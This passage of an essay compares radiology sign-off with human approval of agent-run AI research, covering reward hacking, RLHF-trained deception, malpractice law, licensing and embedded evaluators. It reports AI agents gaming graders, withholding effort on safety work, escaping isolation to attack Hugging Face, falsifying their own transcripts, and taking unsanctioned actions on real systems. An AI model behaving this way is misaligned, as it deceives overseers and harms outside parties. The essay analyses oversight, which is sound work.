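A radiologist sees a tumour as it looks on the day of the scan, rather than the least suspicious of ten versions. Screening does involve some mild selection, since the cancers present at the next round include those that radiologists missed at the last one, and these may be harder to see than average. But catching some tumours does not make similar ones fainter.

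Most errors by radiology software are also unrelated to who reviews the scan. A program may miss a nodule because its training data contained few like it or came from a different scanner, and it would miss the same nodule whoever signed the report. A hospital can therefore measure how often the software and the radiologist miss the same cancers, and expect the figure to hold until the software, the scanners or the patients change. Their errors are still correlated, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect.

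Unlike tumours, however, radiology software can be shaped to pass review, because people choose which version to sell. A developer who tries many versions on one test set and releases the best is, perhaps without noticing, doing roughly what the agent did with its ten variants. This selection may partly explain why software performs worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals, although differences between hospitals could also explain it. The newer mammography program in the Norwegian comparison improved only on cancers that radiologists had found, which could happen if developers mostly improve their software on such cases.

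If a company trained report-drafting software on which sentences radiologists left unchanged before signing, the training would reward correct sentences and also wrong ones that radiologists tend not to notice. A hospital could then see fewer corrections each year and conclude that the drafts were improving faster than they were.

Radiology can also have a real adversary. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues showed that software could add convincing lung tumours to CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering misdiagnosed nearly all of the altered scans, and they still misdiagnosed most after learning that some were fake. This was only a demonstration, and an attacker would first need access to a hospital's images. But because the scans were false, it is a serious exception to the idea that a radiologist can always fall back on the scan.

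The claim that radiology is non-adversarial is therefore true of the disease and mostly true of today's software. Whether it is true of the images depends on computer security. A hospital can try to keep outside attackers off its network, whereas a research agent produces the result that the signer has to judge, often after training that rewarded it for winning approval.

### Training on human approval

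The usual method for this kind of training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch by comparing small language models before and after the training on two kinds of task.

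In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a short program, and the evaluator had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run tests. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong one.

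| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In terms of the earlier example, training mostly hid the flaws instead of removing them. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluator thought of.

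The study's most convincing evidence is a comparison in which Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of human approval. That model became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often. So the problem was mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators could still be right about most outputs from a model trained on approval, but their approval would overstate how much the model had improved.

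Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately built to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A lab that tests its defences only against deliberate deception may therefore have little protection against errors selected by training for approval.

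The study's models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's agents. The evaluators had minutes rather than days. For the programs, the reward was only a proxy for human approval, though it correlated with evaluators' judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). A research signer who can rerun the code is in a better position than these evaluators. But agents now produce much longer and more complicated work, and the study gives no reason to expect that to make errors shaped to pass review easier to find.

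Later evidence about stronger agents fits this pattern but is less controlled. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes agents as sloppy and prone to overselling their work, especially when the work is hard to check. It notes that its author often uses AI for such tasks, which probably makes these problems more common and more visible in his case. The inflated write-ups that Owen and Bye found at Epoch AI are firmer evidence, because the two could compare the claims with measured results. Neither source isolates approval training as the cause, and an agent might also oversell because it learned from papers that do.

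### Measured reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was for. It can be a selected error, if training merely reinforced a shortcut, or deliberate deception, if the agent also hides the shortcut. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks but in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought a likely reason for the difference was that o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. If so, whether an agent looks honest can depend on what it knows about its reviewer.

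In early 2026, METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of the results, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The rate among successful runs matters because nobody submits a failed run for approval. If cheating makes success more likely, it will be more common among the results a signer sees than among all runs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is limited as a public account because companies could drop out without anyone knowing and could redact information about themselves.

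These rates can't be combined with the 2.4% from Chen and colleagues' study, which had clear rules and a monitor for the code. Together, the results suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task and on the information the agent has about the scoring, so applying one project's rate to another is risky.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents write fixed answers to the tests that check their work, and sometimes reason openly about how to fool the grader. It cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. This partly helps a signer who can read that reasoning, since most of the cheating left a visible explanation. But Thaman also suggests that models often present their exploits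 as legitimate problem-solving, and a tired reader may accept the justification along with the result.

### Agents that studied their scorer

The most extreme documented case began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had got in. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not give access to the flag, and agents given those tasks began to look for other ways to get a passing score.

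METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

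Within hours of first making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal flags. They held back from using this method because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents put most of their joint effort into passing this nonexistent check, partly by making their own records misleading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some passages, though always on a small scale.

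The altered records are the most worrying part for a research signer, who may have only the trace to check an agent's report against. An agent that expects someone to read its trace has a reason to make the trace look good. A mammogram shows the same thing whether or not someone will read it, and a person who wanted to alter one would first need access to it.

The 7% comes from METR's sample of agents that had found the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched, so it is not a rate for agents in general. Many of the sampled agents had tasks that no honest method could solve. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze it. The exercise also asked for attacks on software, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses. However, research can involve impossible tasks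 too. Whenever a lab asks for an improvement that isn't possible, the honest answer is a negative result, which may earn no reward.

### Recklessness without concealment

An agent's account can mislead people even when the agent isn't trying to deceive them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. It found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the incidents.

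In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but would have missed the upload, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

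Anthropic's staff initially made a similar mistake. In July, they wrote that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, they wrote that they should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' statements.

They changed their minds after some experiments. They reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with the evidence edited to make a simulation less plausible. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the outputs it had seen, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model with none of the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model's own earlier reasoning seems to have influenced how it interpreted the evidence, and a signer who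 reads a long trace from the beginning is exposed to the same reasoning in the same order.

The finding about concealment also has limits. When Anthropic later asked Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic was assessing its own models and had studied one of the four incidents less closely than the others, though METR has agreed to investigate all four independently. The finding does not cover a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs there, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

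### Whether current agents sabotage research

None of these incidents involved an agent corrupting a study to mislead the people who relied on it. Reviewers would probably be bad at noticing such sabotage. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors did little better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted safety research from honest research. A signer's safety therefore depends heavily on whether agents attempt sabotage.

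The best direct evidence is reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5) in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. Each had to help improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself, and none was told to sabotage anything. Some of the research aimed to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, for instance, so an assistant trying to protect its own goals would have had a reason to do the work badly.

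Souly and colleagues found no instance of sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. The two newest Claude models often refused to help with research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. Refusals slow the work down, but the signer can see them, so they do not give anyone a false result. In a related 2026 study, which Shenoy and colleagues summarize, Robert Kirk and colleagues also found no spontaneous sabotage, though models sometimes continued sabotage that the researchers had begun on the models' behalf.

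Shenoy and colleagues also describe newer, less reassuring evidence from an OpenAI report, last updated in November 2026, on models that withheld help in internal safety research without saying so. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research than when it presented matching tasks differently. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model said it intended to hold back. Holding back effort is less serious than falsifying a result, and the gap doesn't prove intent. But a low-effort search for a dangerous behaviour may find nothing, and the written result would look the same as that of a thorough search that found nothing.

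METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved both overstepping the task and some deception. The catalogue includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people, but it is strong evidence that deception happens in practice.

The clean test results are weaker evidence if the models recognized that they were being tested. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios to resemble an ordinary coding assistant's work, but the early version of Opus 4.5 still mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These figures leave out any cases in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that would commit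 sabotage only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

The problem has grown with newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But according to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra's output also mentions being under evaluation much more often than Sol's. This makes it hard to tell whether Astra behaves better or is better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered, but lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

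If 1,000 independent tests find no sabotage, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. A lab that approves 10,000 studies a year could therefore still receive up to 30 sabotaged ones. If the agent can tell a test from real work, the 0.3% limit applies only to the tests.

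## Licences, malpractice and what a signer stands to lose

Tests can't rule out rare errors or sabotage, so much depends on how carefully the signer checks the work. The law gives radiologists reasons to be careful. They need a licence to sign reports, they can lose it, and a patient harmed by a careless report can sue them. A person who approves agent-run research needs no licence, and usually nobody can sue them for approving a bad study.

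### What a radiologist needs before signing

American rules for mammography are unusually specific. They are in the same federal regulation as the outcomes audit, eCFR's *Quality standards*. A physician who reads mammograms must have a state medical licence and either certification from a specialty board that the FDA recognizes or at least three months of documented training in reading mammograms. The physician must also have completed 60 hours of education in mammography and read 240 examinations under a qualified reader's supervision, normally within the six months before starting to read alone.

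The physician must then read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and earn 15 education credits every 36 months. Starting on a new type of mammography requires eight hours of training first. Anyone who falls short of 960 must read under supervision, either for 240 examinations or for as many as it takes to reach 960, whichever is fewer. The minimum is equivalent to 480 a year, less than a tenth of the British minimum, so it keeps a reader from losing much skill but doesn't make anyone an expert.

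The software is regulated too. Any device used in mammography must have met the FDA's requirements for its intended use, which specifies a task and often who may use the device. For example, the authorization for ContaCT, a stroke product, limits its mobile app to neurovascular specialists and people with similar training (quoted in West).

Lotz and Wenzel point out that a hospital validates a laboratory analyzer against reference standards and then doesn't recheck it at every use, which works because the task stays the same. It is hard to see an equivalent for a research agent, which gets a different task each time. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating the individual tools that an agent calls, such as a database query, but a human would still need to review which tools the agent chose and what inputs it gave them.

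### What can follow a missed diagnosis

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the United States and Germany. A physician breaches the duty by failing to meet the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances. American juries decide whether the physician met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the court normally appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the question.

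Missing an abnormality is not automatically a breach, since careful radiologists also miss things. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on why this is hard to explain to a jury. Once an expert has pointed out the lesion, jurors can see it too and wonder how a trained person could have missed it. The radiologists who reviewed old scans of interval cancers also had the advantage of hindsight.

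AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* summarizes a 2026 analysis of 399,568 American malpractice cases across all specialties. Diagnostic error was involved in 71.3% of the radiology cases and 27.6% of the others, and the average radiology payment since 2010 was $344,197. The data come from a national register of payments, so they don't show how many errors never led to a claim. The researchers suggest that images contribute to the high payments because an expert witness can re-examine a scan years later, unlike a bedside conversation.

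Insurance usually covers the payment, but the radiologist still has to go through the lawsuit, and hospitals and licensing boards can later look up the payment in the register. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey on who should answer for harm involving AI, in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

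### West's argument and the replies to it

West thinks these legal arrangements explain much of why radiologists still have jobs. He gives three reasons why their experience does not generalize:

- Patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist.
- Medical providers can't bill for an AI radiologist.
- Malpractice insurance does not cover AI radiology, and some insurers exclude all malpractice caused by AI.

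West checked the first two on a sample of ten AI radiology products. Patients could not legally use any of them. Only one had a billing code, and a provider could use that code only if a person had also done some of the work. The sample is small. If a quarter of all products were open to patients, a random ten would still include none about 6% of the time. He also had a language model pick the ten, so well-known products may be overrepresented, though he verified each product himself.

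A commenter called titotal objected that patients are the wrong buyers to consider, because they have to go to a hospital for the scan anyway. Titotal thought a hospital could more realistically replace radiologists by having other staff take the scans and an AI company interpret them. West replied that what matters is whether the user has a licence. He said a technician could not make the diagnosis, and he doubted that a business would take on the malpractice risk without insurance. But he wasn't sure how much the law would let a technician do, and he asked for someone with legal experience to comment.

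The commenter also objected that the rules may exist because the software isn't good enough yet. West partly agreed, but he thinks the bar is very high. He compares this to eyeglasses, which American businesses can't give to patients until a licensed person has examined their eyes. Works in Progress also describes regulators and insurers as reluctant to approve or cover fully autonomous models, but treats this as one obstacle among several. West thinks it understates the legal obstacles.

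The second objection matters more for research sign-off. The rule requiring a radiologist is some evidence that human review works if regulators insist on it because software still makes errors that a radiologist would catch, but radiologists' continued employment is no evidence of that if the rule mainly protects their profession. Both explanations are probably partly true. Software loses accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals, but AIRead made fewer serious misses than the radiologists in its comparison, and the rules treat strong and weak products much alike.

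Either way, West's conclusion holds for AI research, because none of his three protections exists there. No general law stops a lab from acting on an agent's result that no person has reviewed. Labs don't bill an insurer for each study, so no insurer can refuse to pay for an unsigned one. Another commenter on West's post predicted that doctors would use their control over entry to the profession to resist automation. AI researchers have no such control, and many of them are paid to build systems that automate their own work.

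### Mock jurors and the radiologist who overruled the software

Actual verdicts offer little guidance on how courts will treat a radiologist who disagrees with AI, because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest take years. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors. In the 2025 experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

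| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The *false omission rate* is the share of scans the software passes that are abnormal. This is the bad share of passed work calculated earlier. The *false discovery rate* is the share of scans the software flags that are normal.

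In the brain bleed case, jurors were significantly harsher on the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed, but not significantly more lenient when the AI had missed it too. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably, and disclosing a false discovery rate of 50% removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The lung cancer results were in the same direction, but the effects were smaller.

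In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that AI makes mistakes. That explains the effect of the 50% rate well, but it explains the effect of the 1% rate less well, since software that is wrong about only one normal result in a hundred sounds very good. Jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if even a good program missed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

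The follow-up, published in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse, and ordered a CT scan to rule one out. The software correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

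*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compares jurors' verdicts on two versions of a case. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI flag, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the same radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the flag and reached the wrong conclusion both times. (This is different from double reading, in which two people judge the case.) AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the one for cases without AI.

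The patient was equally badly off in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice had an extra chance to find the bleed, so jurors were apparently giving credit for the procedure. It deserves some credit, because only a reading made before the software's marks appear is free of their influence. But a signer could also get credit for steps that look careful and catch nothing, and a research lab could easily adopt a checklist of such steps.

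These are also only answers to a short written case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. The researchers don't know whether two reads would protect a radiologist when the software also misses the bleed. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the lower liability against the extra reading time.

### How liability encourages deference

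In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's coauthors, says these attitudes give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. If they disagree and are wrong, the patient's lawyer will use the disagreement against them. But when they go along with a false alarm, the patient has the worry and discomfort of more tests, and everyone shares the cost.

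A little arithmetic shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the software has flagged a scan that looks normal to the radiologist, and q is the chance that the flag is right. Let L be what it would cost the radiologist to overrule a correct flag, and F what it would cost them to order a needless test. Overruling the software is in the radiologist's own interest only if qL is less than (1 − q)F, which means

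q < F / (F + L)

If a missed bleed is 999 times as bad for the radiologist as a needless test, a self-interested radiologist should overrule the software only when its flag has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. For the patient, a missed bleed might be only 99 times as bad as a needless test, which would put the threshold at 1 in 100. Between those two thresholds, the radiologist orders a test that the patient would be better off without. A harsher jury makes a missed bleed worse for the radiologist, which widens the range in which this happens.

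In every version of the experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, the radiologist missed something. Jurors never judged a radiologist who harmed a patient by accepting a false flag. In the stroke case, that error could mean a patient without a bleed gets t-PA too late or not at all. If juries punished it as severely as a miss, the incentive to defer would be weaker.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested a treatment decision and got a similar result. Participants read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, then gave a woman with ovarian cancer a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy that harmed her. They rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for the 1,202 American participants.

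| Dose the patient received | Physician followed the AI | Physician overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Physicians who gave the same treatment were rated 0.42 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the patient received. The 248 German physicians in the study, who stand in for court-appointed experts, also rated a colleague lower for rejecting the AI's advice when that advice was standard care (5.31, against 6.03 for accepting it). So this isn't only a weakness of lay juries. German laypeople rated a physician who gave the standard dose higher when the AI agreed, but its agreement made no significant difference for the nonstandard dose.

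A research lab could create the same incentive without a court if it recorded an AI reviewer's objections to each study and blamed the signer whenever a study the reviewer had objected to turned out to be wrong. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations objected to every draft it saw. With a reviewer like that, any approval would look reckless in hindsight, so signers would reject sound work to protect themselves. Labs also rarely know how often their AI reviewers are wrong, so they would not have the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient.

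### What a research signer answers for

Researchers face consequences for bad work, but most of these depend on publication. Journals generally refuse to list an AI system as an author. *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026) gives the usual reason, that a language model can't be held accountable for consequences. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has the same rule and makes human authors responsible for whatever a model contributed. A journal can retract a paper if its results prove unreliable, and a conference can reject one outright. The 2026 policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models, held them responsible for the content, and allowed rejection without review for violations.

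Authorship rules ensure that a paper has a named author but don't specify how much of the work that person must have checked. Lotz and Wenzel cite evidence that, in roughly a quarter to a half of citations, current models with web search attach a real and relevant source that doesn't support the specific claim. An author can sign a paper full of such citations without breaking any of these rules.

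Misconduct procedures are tougher but narrower. The US Public Health Service, the largest public funder of American medical research, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The revised regulation, which universities have had to follow since January 2026, defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. Agents are known to invent results sometimes, so a signer who approves an agent-run study without checking for this might be reckless under this definition, even if they had no idea anything was wrong. The penalties can include a ban on federal funding.

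An AI company that pays for its own research is outside this system, and much of what its signers approve never reaches a journal. That leaves the employer, who can dismiss a careless signer. But the employer also wants the result, often by a deadline, and can just as easily lose patience with a careful signer. A hospital may also press a radiologist to read faster, but the state issues the radiologist's licence, so the hospital can't take it away or hand the signing to someone without one.

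### Why malpractice law fits research badly

Suppose a researcher approves an agent's study that wrongly concludes that a training method stops a model from deceiving users. The company trains its next model with this method and three others, and a year later the model gives some customers false information that costs them money. The customers could try to sue the researcher for malpractice, but they would struggle to prove each of the three things required.

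A duty of care is hard to establish for a research signer, who has no relationship with the company's customers. A radiologist owes care to the patient whose scan they read. A research signer works for a company, and a mistake may harm people including users of a future model and other labs that build on the study, most of whom will never know the study existed.

To establish a breach, the customers would have to show what a reasonably careful signer would have done, and there is no agreed standard for that. NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line, and the graders in the shadow evaluations needed days. One expert witness could say that a competent signer reruns the main experiment with new seeds. Another could say that reading the report is normal practice, and both would be describing real labs. A jury also couldn't see the mistake for itself, as it can when an expert points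 to a lesion on a scan.

Causation may be the hardest part. In the mock-jury case, a doctor gave a patient t-PA because of the radiologist's report, and the drug caused brain damage. The model's deception, by contrast, could have come from the other three methods, later training or the way someone deployed it. The company might also have released the model even if the signer had rejected the study.

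The law could change some of this. A professional body could write a standard of review, and a legislature could create a duty to the public. The law could do much less about causation when the harm is late and spread across many people, each of whom may have lost too little to sue. Individual liability could also leave future reviewers with less to check. Lawyers can use a stored scan against a radiologist and could use a trace in the same way, so a lab that feared lawsuits might keep shorter records.

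### Outside evaluators inside the labs

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine their work from inside, which could provide some of the independence that a company's own signers lack. Earlier arrangements gave evaluators much less freedom. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

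In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the six-member team's conclusions. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

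METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers are therefore in roughly the position of a patient who gets the radiologist's report but not the scan. They have to trust the evaluator, though they know what is missing.

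OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is close to research sign-off.

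OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but he considers the partners credible and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

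The main argument for working inside the company is that tests of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models still in development. Evaluators also can't learn from a finished model whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents, or how staff respond to alerts.

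Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic published its terms a month after the essay appeared, and the lack of a veto partly addresses the criticism. The objection about revocable authority still stands. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, and an American mammography facility can't legally keep operating if it turns away its annual inspector.

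The evaluators are more like that inspector than like a second radiologist. Six people can examine how a company reviews its research, and may find that its signers approve studies without reading the code. They can't recheck each study, because a single search by Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 150 methods in two days. The company's own staff remain responsible for individual studies.

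### Lawsuits against the company

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack shows how the law can reach AI research without a malpractice claim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It names two OpenAI entities and up to 100 unidentified defendants. It does not name the people who approved the tests, although the state could add some of them later. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

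A public nuisance case avoids some of the difficulties with malpractice because the state sues on behalf of the public and doesn't need a patient. Bonta also addresses the missing standard of care by alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and then broke its own internal policies. If the court accepts this, a company's published promises about review could become a standard that others can hold it to, though companies might respond by promising less.

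The suit alleges, among other things, that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case is about agents that broke out of a test and left obvious traces at another company. A false research result that someone approved and others believed would be much harder to discover and to bring to court.

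Lawsuits can name individuals. Florida sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, who runs the company, in June over harm to ChatGPT users, with claims that include negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A researcher who approves a study has far less influence than Altman over how much time and computing power go into review, and less money to pay damages. It makes more sense to hold the company liable, since it decides how many studies each signer must review.

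### Whether to license research signers

Company liability gives a lab a reason to want good review, but it doesn't make any particular signer competent or independent. A licence might help with both. A signer who refused to approve a weak study could be replaced only by another licence holder. Training could follow the mammography rules, with new signers reviewing a set number of studies under supervision, keeping in practice, and returning to supervised work after a long break. Lotz and Wenzel worry that people who have never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. A licence could require that experience before agents make it rare.

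The strongest argument against licensing is that nobody knows how to test for the skill. A radiologist who reads 240 mammograms under supervision learns from someone whose own readings have been compared with biopsies. Few researchers have had their approvals compared with anything, so a supervisor might pass on habits that don't work. Requiring a set number of approvals would do harm if it rewarded people for signing quickly. An exam would also go out of date. The federal rules require eight hours of training on a new type of mammography, which works because new types are rare, but research agents change every few months.

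Another objection follows from West's argument. A licence protects its holder whether or not their review catches errors, and once a profession depends on a signature, its members have a reason to defend the requirement after it stops being useful. The requirement could also shut out independent researchers and small academic groups, who can't afford a licensed signer and whose mistakes usually do less damage. And a company could use a licensed signer as someone to blame, while giving them an hour for a review that takes two days.

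A narrower licence would avoid some of these drawbacks. It could apply only to high-stakes approvals, such as a decision that a model is safe to release or that agents' results are good enough to train its successor. Few people would need one, and academic research would be unaffected. But these decisions depend heavily on the kind of conceptual judgment for which feedback is weakest, and which examiners would therefore find hardest to measure.

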